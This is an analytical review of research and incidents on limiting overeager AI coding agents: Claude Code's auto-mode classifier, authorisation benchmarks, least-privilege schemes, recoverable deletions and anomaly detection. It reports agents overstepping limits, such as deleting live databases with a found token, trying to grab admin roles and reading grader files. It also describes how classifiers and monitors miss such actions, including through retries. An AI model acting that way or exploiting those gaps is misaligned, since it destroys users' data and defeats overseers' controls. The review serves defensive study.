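The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The second stage cut false alarms among them from about 850 to about 40, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. These account for roughly three-fifths of the overeager actions that got through.

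If errors were independent, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would give a session of 200 actions about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). That is why Claude Code lets the agent continue after a block, but this also gives an overeager agent more chances. With a 17% miss rate, and again assuming independent errors, an agent that tried three versions of an unauthorised action would get at least one through 43% of the time.

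The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion *p* from *n* cases, gives the range around the 17%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval for the 9/52 rate is about 9% to 30%. For the data thefts, it is about 4% to 7%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the rates.

The difference in motive may not explain the difference in results either. Besides the misleading approvals in real sessions, the two sets involve different kinds of harm. Every theft sends data outside the company, while the overeager actions include deletions and changes to shared systems. Many of the synthetic thefts were disguised, which should have made them harder to catch. Anthropic also tuned the first stage using the same 52 actions, so the classifier might do worse on new ones.

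OpenAI's results suggest that what a reviewer catches depends a good deal on the kind of harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer, which checks actions by OpenAI's coding agent that would leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions. However, the 99.3% covers only attacks that ran outside code, exposed secrets or uploaded data. With deletions and tampering included, the rate fell to 90.2%, almost the same as for overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed attacks were allowed because they weren't serious enough to block.

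### Finding consent that isn't there

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

This mistake is especially easy to make with overeager agents. An overeager agent is pursuing the user's goal, so the conversation will nearly always contain a request that seems to cover what it did, which is rarely true of a thief. The second stage may make the mistake more likely, because a model reasoning about whether to release an action has time to find the request and reason its way to accepting it.

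Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. A stricter reading of consent would presumably have blocked more of what users wanted. People also find some of these judgements hard. A user who says "clean up the PR" might be annoyed by a force-push or by being asked to approve one.

### A test built from vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests that left the limits of permission unclear, and reported a miss rate of 81%.

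The 128 requests covered four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, clearing out stored files and cleaning up branches. They varied in how precisely they identified the target, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change and what it had to leave alone. In one task, it could cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

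The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The published percentages imply that 142 of these were unauthorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142, and its classifier reviewed and passed another 64. The remaining 51 did not go through the classifier because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in that folder, so an agent that couldn't find the usual command could edit the record instead.

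The unreviewed edits explain only part of the gap between 17% and 81%. The classifier missed 70.3% of the 91 unauthorised actions it did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their workload, which they designed to be ambiguous, and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. The permitted targets were the same whether the request was vague or exact. With a vague request, a classifier that couldn't see the results of the agent's searches had little chance of telling one job from another with a similar name.

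It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed (31.9%), compared with 29.7% of the unauthorised ones. Because these rates are so close, a block on these requests was almost no evidence of whether the user had authorised the action.

The classifier seems to have responded to how dangerous an action was rather than whether it was authorised. It often stopped agents from deleting many branches at once but rarely from deleting a single wrong branch. The share of authorised actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8% when the task involved live systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on the scale of an operation and did not check whether the user had authorised each target, though the mix of tasks may account for some of the pattern.

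Some false alarms were repeats, because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time. The test also used a single model, ran each request once and relied on an AI judge, although changing every label where the judge and a human disagreed would have lowered the miss rate only from 81% to 79.6%. The 81% suggests that Anthropic's 17% depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves, but it is not an estimate for everyday work.

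### When the command isn't enough

Even the danger of an action can be hard to judge from the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it might remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

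Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a harmless counterpart with the same request and the same command. They tested auto mode's design, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks when the classifier reviewed the commands, compared with 71.6% when nothing did.

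They then tried their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changed, and has an AI model compare the changes with the user's request. If the model flags a problem, Caper undoes all the changes. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless counterparts. When the same model had the full conversation but no record of the changes, it could not tell whether its suspicions about a command were justified. Harm was then 17.6%, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

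In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to run a particular command to update a database. The command also deleted three tables. A monitor that only checked the command against the request would have approved it, because they matched. The user had authorised the command but hardly the loss of the tables, and a reviewer could notice the deletion only by seeing the database shrink.

Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the tasks on which it did best. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark with a wider range of harms, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode's design. Caper also can't undo anything that has left the isolated environment, such as a message to an outside server, so it cuts off network access, which many real jobs need.

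### The same action with and without permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates authorisation by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, an employee with authority to approve refunds of up to $100 is allowed to refund a customer $75, but not after a manager withdraws that authority.

They wrote 50 such scenarios, with AI help, and gave each one two sets of facts that permitted the action and two that forbade it. Three people with security experience labelled all 200 cases separately and agreed on 186. A monitor that always blocked, or always allowed, would get exactly half of them right. Jing and colleagues then tested eight AI reviewers on 160 of the cases. Anthropic's classifier was not among them. These are five of the results:

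| Reviewer | Forbidden actions allowed (of 80) | Permitted actions allowed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 |

Qwen3Guard detects fixed categories of harmful content. Jing and colleagues tested whether that ability would carry over to judging whether an action is authorised, and it mostly did not, since a refund isn't hateful or violent, whoever approves it. This is good evidence that a control can be competent at detecting harm but nearly useless at detecting overreach.

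The two perfect scores are encouraging because they show that some models can tell authorised from unauthorised actions when given the policy and the relevant facts. Anthropic's classifier instead has to infer the policy from remarks like "clean up the PR". The harder part is probably working out what the user permitted, though the cases here were also short and involved only one decision each.

Jing and colleagues also found that a high number of blocks can be misleading. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to report its findings in a structured format, and none of the 80 forbidden actions got through. But the software blocked 58 of them because it couldn't read the model's answer, and only 10 of the 80 permitted actions went ahead. Once the researchers forced the model to follow the format, it allowed 71 permitted actions and still no forbidden ones.

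Adding a second reviewer can also block permitted requests. On a separate set of 1,215 requests based on formal access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree removed that error but blocked 171 permitted requests.

The benchmark varies permission but doesn't specify the agent's motive, so it can't show whether a monitor would miss the same unauthorised action equally often from an overeager agent and a scheming one. Other research tests monitors against deliberately deceptive models. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating OpenAI's reviewer as protection against scheming.

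### How well people do

Users should be good at judging whether an action is authorised, since they know what they meant, but it is hard to get them to check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless actions. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, so they evidently do object when a question seems worth their time.

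Anthropic paid for a study to measure this more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

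The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers added very little to the classifier. Only six refused a command that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own company's systems. More importantly, the commands were plainly dangerous, so the study tested whether people notice danger, not whether they can tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. Users' knowledge of what they asked for should help most with that second task. The result is strong evidence that people stop reading prompts, but it only weakly supports the claim that a classifier is better than they are at identifying what a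 user has authorised.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring overeagerness. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

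These are shares of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode produced 24 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 400 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode ones, perhaps because the classifier's blocks made a session more likely to be flagged. The shares would be 6% and 2.4% with no difference in harm. Users also chose their own mode, and people who work on sensitive systems may be more likely to keep manual approval. Anthropic ran the analysis itself, when it was about to make auto mode the default.

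### Outside testing and later changes

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which the classifier would miss. It shared recommendations and some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and kept others for a second test. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work.

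Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so Anthropic probably didn't just patch the examples Apollo had shared. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted, so the 7% can't replace the 17% as an estimate of the miss rate for overeager actions. Neither company states in its account who paid for the work.

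Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists user authorisation among the unsolved problems for developers of monitors. A monitor needs the user's informed consent, but users may leave an agent running for days and don't want constant questions.

Most of the changes Anthropic has announced help the classifier recognise dangerous actions. It now checks where a code upload is going and whether a command to reset a project would destroy unsaved work. Another change removes the need to judge whether the user consented to some of the worst actions. Auto mode now refuses to send secrets or private code outside the company even if the user seems to have approved it, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This works for data theft because few users need to send such data out, but a similar ban on deleting files would make the agent much less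 useful.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, new sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default, and some actions still skip the classifier. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He would prefer to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

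## Whether least privilege stops agents from misusing access they need

Willison wants to keep agents away from anything they could damage, which amounts to strict least privilege. That works well for access an agent doesn't need. But an agent that maintains a database needs permission to change it, and the same permission usually allows changes nobody asked for.

An agent's credential usually permits more actions than its task requires, and the task usually requires more than the user authorised. Least privilege brings the credential's permissions closer to what the task requires. It can't bring either closer to what the user authorised, because a server that checks a token has no information about what the user meant.

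### Deciding which branches to delete

At Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Suppose the shared server held 40 branches: the main version of the project, 18 people were working on, 12 old ones the user had created, and 9 old ones belonging to colleagues. The agent's token could change or delete all of them.

An administrator could protect the main branch, since cleaning up never requires deleting it. If the hosting service allowed it, the administrator could also replace the agent's token with one that can only delete branches. The agent could still delete the other 39 of the 40 branches, although the user wanted only 12 deleted.

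If the user meant only the copies on their own machine, the task required no access to the server, and withholding the token would have prevented the harm. But somebody would have had to know that before the job began. The administrator could also match the token exactly to the mandate by limiting it to 12 named branches, but someone would first have to pick those branches from the list, which is most of the work the user wanted to hand over.

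*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software that has permission to read, export, create and delete records. An organisation may have good reasons to grant all four permissions, but a request to show last month's records justifies only reading. The paper proposes letting a user's request narrow the standing permissions but never widen them. There is little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control dealt with well-meaning actions outside the task.

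### The same refusal for every agent

If an agent's access token can't delete shared branches, the server rejects every attempt, whether the agent is overeager or scheming, which no classifier can guarantee. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues for removing credentials in advance because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons.

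Least privilege refuses scheming and overeager agents alike when they lack permission, but it probably protects less against the overeager ones. It removes access that the task doesn't need, which a scheming agent is more likely to seek. For example, an agent secretly trying to copy the company's code needs a way to send it outside the network, which a task like tidying branches may not require. Overeager agents tend to go wrong close to the task, using permissions they would have under almost any sensible policy.

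On the other hand, Noyan notes that a scheming agent could wait until someone with broad permissions assigns it a task. An overeager agent has no reason to wait.

### Access found along the way

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch while working in the staging environment, which is kept separate for testing. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete what turned out to be the live database. The command took nine seconds and deleted the backups too.

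Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, which doesn't require permission to delete storage. Crane writes that Railway, the hosting company, offered no narrower token. But Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a user could have limited a token to one workspace, project or environment. It also says that the setup process didn't make this choice obvious.

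A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted to manage domains, which presumably pointed to the live service, and a token for the live environment might still have let the agent delete the live volume. Preventing that would have required limiting the token to certain operations as well as to one environment. Crane says Railway's tokens had no such limit on operations, and Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

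The agent went looking for a token because it had run into a problem with its task. This is a problem for least privilege, which makes some actions fail by design and so can create the same situation. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to obstacles. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege tools and three more powerful ones. Any one of these tools could complete the task, but six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks.

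The researchers made the low-privilege tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after one low-privilege tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. The agents had permission to use every tool, so this wasn't quite overreach, and a dropped connection isn't a refusal. Still, an agent that responds to a broken tool by switching to a more powerful one may well respond to a refusal in the same way. This isn't certain, since agents in Lim and Neo's audits seldom used the colleague's login they could have found.

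Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop them from using powerful tools unnecessarily. One method raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of unnecessary use of powerful tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success with training aimed directly at privilege use, which lowered the rate of unnecessary use in a similar model, Qwen3-8B, from 64.9% to 27%.

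Access systems can limit only the access they issue, so they have trouble with credentials that an agent finds. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a further check whenever a permitted action gives the agent access to something new. In the PocketOS case, such a check would have had to detect that a file the agent was allowed to read contained a token it wasn't allowed to use, and keeping the token out of the file would have been simpler.

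### Access that comes with the account

Many agents work through their user's account and can do whatever the user can. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with one of the site's older access tokens. When asked to summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the assistant would need permission to change code if the user then asked it to fix a failing build.

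Companies usually have an administrator who decides what access staff get. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that with agents, there may be only a user who types a request and may know little about security.

In July 2025, Replit gave too much access to its coding agent, which builds and runs software for users. The agent deleted a live database belonging to a user, Lemkin, during a code freeze, an instruction to leave the code alone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible (Fortune, 2025).

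The Replit agent needed permission to change the development database, but not the live one. Without permission to change the live database, it could not have deleted the data. The freeze was only an instruction, so it did not block the command. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit then began separating the two databases automatically. The drawback is that the agent can no longer apply finished changes to the live system without help.

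Separation helps less when the job involves the live system. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Read-only access would have prevented this if the agent only needed to read the footage. If it had to move or rename files, it needed permission to change them, and the owner would have had to rule out deletion separately.

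### Access widened for convenience

A company that starts with narrow permissions may not keep them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Almost all of them had written a broad one. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because a Python script can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can.

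The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Prompts were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These figures measure the removal of checks, not an increase in access. A rule that allows Python removes the point at which somebody might have stopped the agent, but it doesn't let the agent open any file that the user's account couldn't already open. Auto mode ignores the broad rules so that its classifier can review those commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

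Agents can also expand access themselves. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, the extra access would have remained after the task was done, and whoever received it might never have noticed.

Access also builds up without agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's finding that the identities it studied on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Neither figure isolates human staff, and both measure excess permissions rather than skipped prompts, so they don't show whether access grows faster around agents than around people.

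The consequences may differ more than the rates. An employee may never find out about most of the systems their account can open, but an agent that runs into an obstacle may try several such systems within minutes.

### Permissions for one task

Companies give employees permissions by role partly because nobody could work out a new set for each task. But an agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can predict from it which permissions the agent will need. Noyan tested this on tasks from six departments of an imaginary company, with 15 permissions weighted by risk. The baseline gave every task all 15 permissions.

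Limiting each department to the permissions for its role removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small AI model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%. But 23% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% reduction includes those wrongly removed permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and none of the versions met that threshold.

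Besides losing work, those wrong refusals may lead an overeager agent to look for another way to finish the task. A well-behaved agent would stop and ask for the missing permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging authorization systems on wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they prevent.

It can also be hard to tell which permission is narrowest. Permission to read one person's entire mailbox and permission to read the subject lines in everyone's might both be enough for a task, but neither contains the other. A program that looks for the least privilege therefore needs a way to rank them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish.

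Predicting permissions better still wouldn't determine which branches to delete, because a permission usually covers a type of action. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to authorise the specific action instead. Under ordinary web permissions, a user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 has to let it transfer any amount to anyone. A $500 limit would help, but the agent could still pay $499 instead of $100.

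In one system, each service works out from the user's request which action to expect. If the user asks to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, Citi supplies the balance, $400, with a digital signature so that the agent can't alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but asks the user before allowing $101 or a payment to anybody else. In tests, the system allowed all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 actions that departed from the request.

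This approach comes closest to enforcing what the user authorised, and it should work equally well against overeager and scheming agents. But Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous. If a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the hosting service would have to guess which branches the user meant, just as the agent did. The approach would also take a lot of work to adopt, because every service involved would need a language model to interpret requests.

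### Expiry, isolation and second approvals

Expiring credentials help most with forgotten access. If a weekly job uses a token that lasts an hour, the token works for only about 0.6% of the week. If Crane's token had expired soon after the work on domains was done, it probably would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

Expiry offers much less protection when the agent needs the token now. Parkinson and colleagues propose granting extra permissions for up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for making changes, with a budget that an agent uses up faster when it holds more power. In their simulated example, an agent that waits until it is ready to change code before asking for permission holds it for 6 minutes instead of 20. Six minutes can still be long enough for serious damage, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme limits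 exposure rather than harm, and they suggest banning access whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use. Short time limits can also interrupt a long job unless the agent can renew its permissions, and automatic renewal removes some of the protection.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. One design in the *Balkanization* survey slowed most test requests by less than 30%, which many companies might accept. The harder problem is that an agent needs access to a shared server to clean it up. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face.

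Separation of duties is an older idea that prevents any one person from completing a sensitive action alone. For example, one employee enters a payment and another approves it. For agents, the equivalent is often a ban on holding two permissions together, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites. These bans mainly address leaks, so they work better against data theft than against an agent deleting the wrong branch.

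Noyan added three such rules and found that they removed no further access while the task-reading model was working. When that model was bypassed, the rules cut the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. A system that blocked one permission only after an agent had used the other could avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

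A second approval could stop a wrong deletion if the approver knows what the user wanted. A second copy of the same model is a doubtful choice of approver, because it may share a scheming agent's aim or misread a vague request in the same way. A human approver may stop reading the approval prompts.

### Making mistakes reversible

Since an agent will sometimes need a dangerous permission, a company can also make the action less dangerous by delaying it. At the time the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, Railway let people undo deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data, extended the delay to the API, and now delays the removal of backups too. An agent with Crane's token could still issue the same command, but Crane would have 48 hours to reverse it.

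Backups work particularly well against overeager agents because they require no judgement about consent and leave the agent free to do its work. An overeager agent also has little reason to defeat the recovery system, whereas a scheming agent might delete the backups first or choose harm that they can't repair. Backups can't bring back code that has left the company, regardless of who sent it or why.

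Keeping deleted data recoverable takes up storage, and a company may have to erase some records immediately for legal reasons. Backups may also be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

Somebody also has to notice the loss in time. Crane knew about the missing database almost at once because the rental firms depended on it. A colleague whose old branch disappeared might not look for it until months after the 48 hours had passed.

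## Whether anomaly detection notices well-meaning overreach

Anomaly detection needs only a record of normal activity, so in principle it could catch overreach that nobody thought to forbid. Nobody has to write down what an agent may do or guess its motive. If an agent deleted a branch, for example, security software could flag the deletion the same day, provided it was unusual enough, while a colleague may not miss the branch for months. But anomaly detection can miss unauthorised actions that resemble normal activity, and the unusual actions it flags are often ones the user wanted.

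### Scoring unusual behaviour

Security firms call the technique behaviour analytics. Splunk's software, for example, compares features such as login frequency and the amount of data read with a baseline of the account's normal activity, and turns the difference into a risk score. IBM's *Defined Peer Group* model raises a user's risk score when their activity differs significantly from that of their group. When a score passes a threshold, the security team gets an alert.

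The simplest score is the number of standard deviations between today's activity and the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is today's count, μ is the usual average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies. Suppose an agent's cleanups delete 15 branches on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the software raises an alert at a score of 3. If the agent deletes the 12 old branches its user wanted gone and 9 that belong to colleagues, the total is 21 and the score is 1.5, too low for an alert. If a user asks the agent to delete 30 old branches and it deletes exactly those, the score is 3.75 and the security team gets an alert.

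A better feature would help. If the software counted only deletions of other people's branches, nine in one day might stand out clearly. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies of machine learning for insider threats and found that the choice of features affected performance more than the complexity of the model, though all the studies used the same family of synthetic data.

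### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely share records of what their employees do, so CERT and a company called ExactData generated artificial ones for a US defence research programme. The resulting dataset, released in 2013, simulates 500 days of logins, emails, web visits, file transfers and use of removable drives in a large organisation. The designers then added a few insiders who follow set scenarios. Jurišić and Tomičić list the five in version 6.2:

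- A user starts logging in after hours, uploads data to WikiLeaks and leaves.
- A user looks for work with competitors and steals data on a thumb drive.
- A system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming mass email.
- A user searches another machine for files and emails them home over three months.
- A user who has been through layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

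All five are theft or sabotage. None of them involves an employee who borrows a password to meet a deadline.

A detector trained on these labelled examples learns to separate thieves and saboteurs from everybody else. One trained only on normal behaviour might also flag an overeager employee, but its score on the dataset would not show this. Any well-meaning rule-breaking in the simulated background would carry no label, so flagging it would count as a false alarm. Glasser and Lindauer, who made the dataset, warned in their paper *Bridging the Gap* that the data could at best confirm that a system detects threats "consistent with the data producers' models of malicious and normal user behavior".

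Some insider-threat datasets include innocent behaviour that looks suspicious. The LANDER project's *Insider Threat Data Corpus* (2016) has six scenarios with real threats and six with false positives. Overreach would need a third category, because the employee means well but the control should still catch the action.

Detection is also easier on CERT data than it would be in most companies. Nearly half the studies in the review used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are malicious. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 are.

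*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a test on version 4.2 of CERT's dataset. Its detector found 81% of the malicious accounts and raised about six false alarms a day, compared with about 80 for a simpler set of rules, but 42% of the accounts it flagged were innocent. The paper presents this as a test on real company data, but CERT's data did not come from a real company.

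Language models can also detect insider threats. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found all four threats in a set of logs, but Claude's false-alarm rate was 10.1% and GPT-4o's was 44.5%. Four threats are too few to show that either model reliably catches threats, and a company could hardly use a detector that flags 44.5% of harmless records.

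*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company with 200 staff, 23 software services and 26 types of attack. Detectors that learned each account's normal behaviour found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. That is fewer than one per thousand logged events, but far more than most teams could investigate. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the same detectors found 7%, though they had only 12 hours to learn what was normal and might have done better with longer. Combining tuned rules and behavioural signals across linked people, machines and services raised the figure to 71%.

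### What counts as normal for an agent

An accountant does roughly the same work every month, but an agent may repair a database in the morning and edit a spreadsheet in the afternoon. It works whenever somebody gives it a task.

Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, found that their detector caught short attacks mainly because activity occurred when the account was usually inactive. An agent that runs day and night has few inactive periods, so it gives a detector less of this signal.

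Agents behave with some regularity. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran 77 tasks three times on each of three models and recorded the commands the agents ran, the files they used and the hosts they contacted. It then scored the similarity of the runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same resources in the same proportions). With GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task averaged 0.60, while sets that included runs of a different task averaged 0.30. Across all three models, the same-task sets were more similar in 92.2% of comparisons.

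This suggests that a company could build a baseline for each kind of task, if it has enough repeated tasks to learn from. But Bühler and colleagues compared each task with the one whose required skills differed most from its own, so telling ordinary tasks apart would probably be harder. An average of 0.60 also leaves a lot of variation between runs of the same task.

One task asked the agent to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. The agent worked in much the same way in two runs. In the third, it searched Bing and DuckDuckGo and ran a download command 32 times that it never used in the other two. A sensitive detector would probably flag this run, though few people who had asked for a citation check would object to a web search.

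Speed is no more reliable as a sign. The same agent software took a median of 103 seconds per task with Terra and 413 with GLM-5.3-Flash, so changing the model could make ordinary work look abnormal.

A company can run many copies of an agent on similar tasks and compare them as a peer group, but this can miss overreach because the copies share habits. If most of them delete leftover files without asking, another copy that does so will look normal.

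*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, describes an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and make the same pattern of connections, to different remote services. A detector that looks only at the pattern has to flag both or neither. The paper concludes that behaviour can't reveal whether a tool is authorised, because that depends on identity and policy. Whether a single deletion is authorised also depends on identity and policy, though the paper goes too far when it says that an agent's actions are by construction what its user asked for.

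### Tests on agents' logs

Research on anomalies in agents' own logs is recent, and most of it is about detecting attacks or errors. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, nine of them on anomaly detection. It classifies two of the nine as work on failed executions, five as work on safety risks and two as both. Some of the safety risks may include overreach, but the review has no separate category for it.

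The test cases in *TrajAD* (2026) are errors that the researchers created by altering correct trajectories. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that learns from agents' past tool calls and doesn't need their prompts or reasoning, because companies often can't obtain these. That makes it easier to install, but without the user's request it can't distinguish an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one that fits the usual pattern.

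In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested behavioural baselines on three kinds of attack: another person takes over an account, the account's behaviour gradually shifts, or planted instructions hijack the agent. Shavit built the test sessions by joining recorded tasks from an older agent. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the baselines caught between 7% and 24% of the malicious events, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

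Shavit also had a language model turn each user's request into a plan, and compared the agent's calls with that plan instead of with past behaviour. This caught 76% of the hijacked calls at the same false-alarm rate. It did no better than chance when another person took over the account, because that person's requests produced plans that matched the attack.

An overeager agent is still working for its real user, so comparing its actions with the user's request might work better than comparing them with its history. But in a separate test, the strictest version of this check flagged 40% of harmless tasks. Also, about six in ten steps in the plans put no limits on the details of a call, so a plan that allows the agent to delete branches might not specify which ones.

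Bühler and colleagues came closest to studying overreach. They took 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. Two people looked through the reports for activity unrelated to the task and found some in 16 of the 88. In eight, the agent had used the network in ways nobody requested, and in six it had read the files used to grade it. The 16 include the citation check, so not all are clear overreach.

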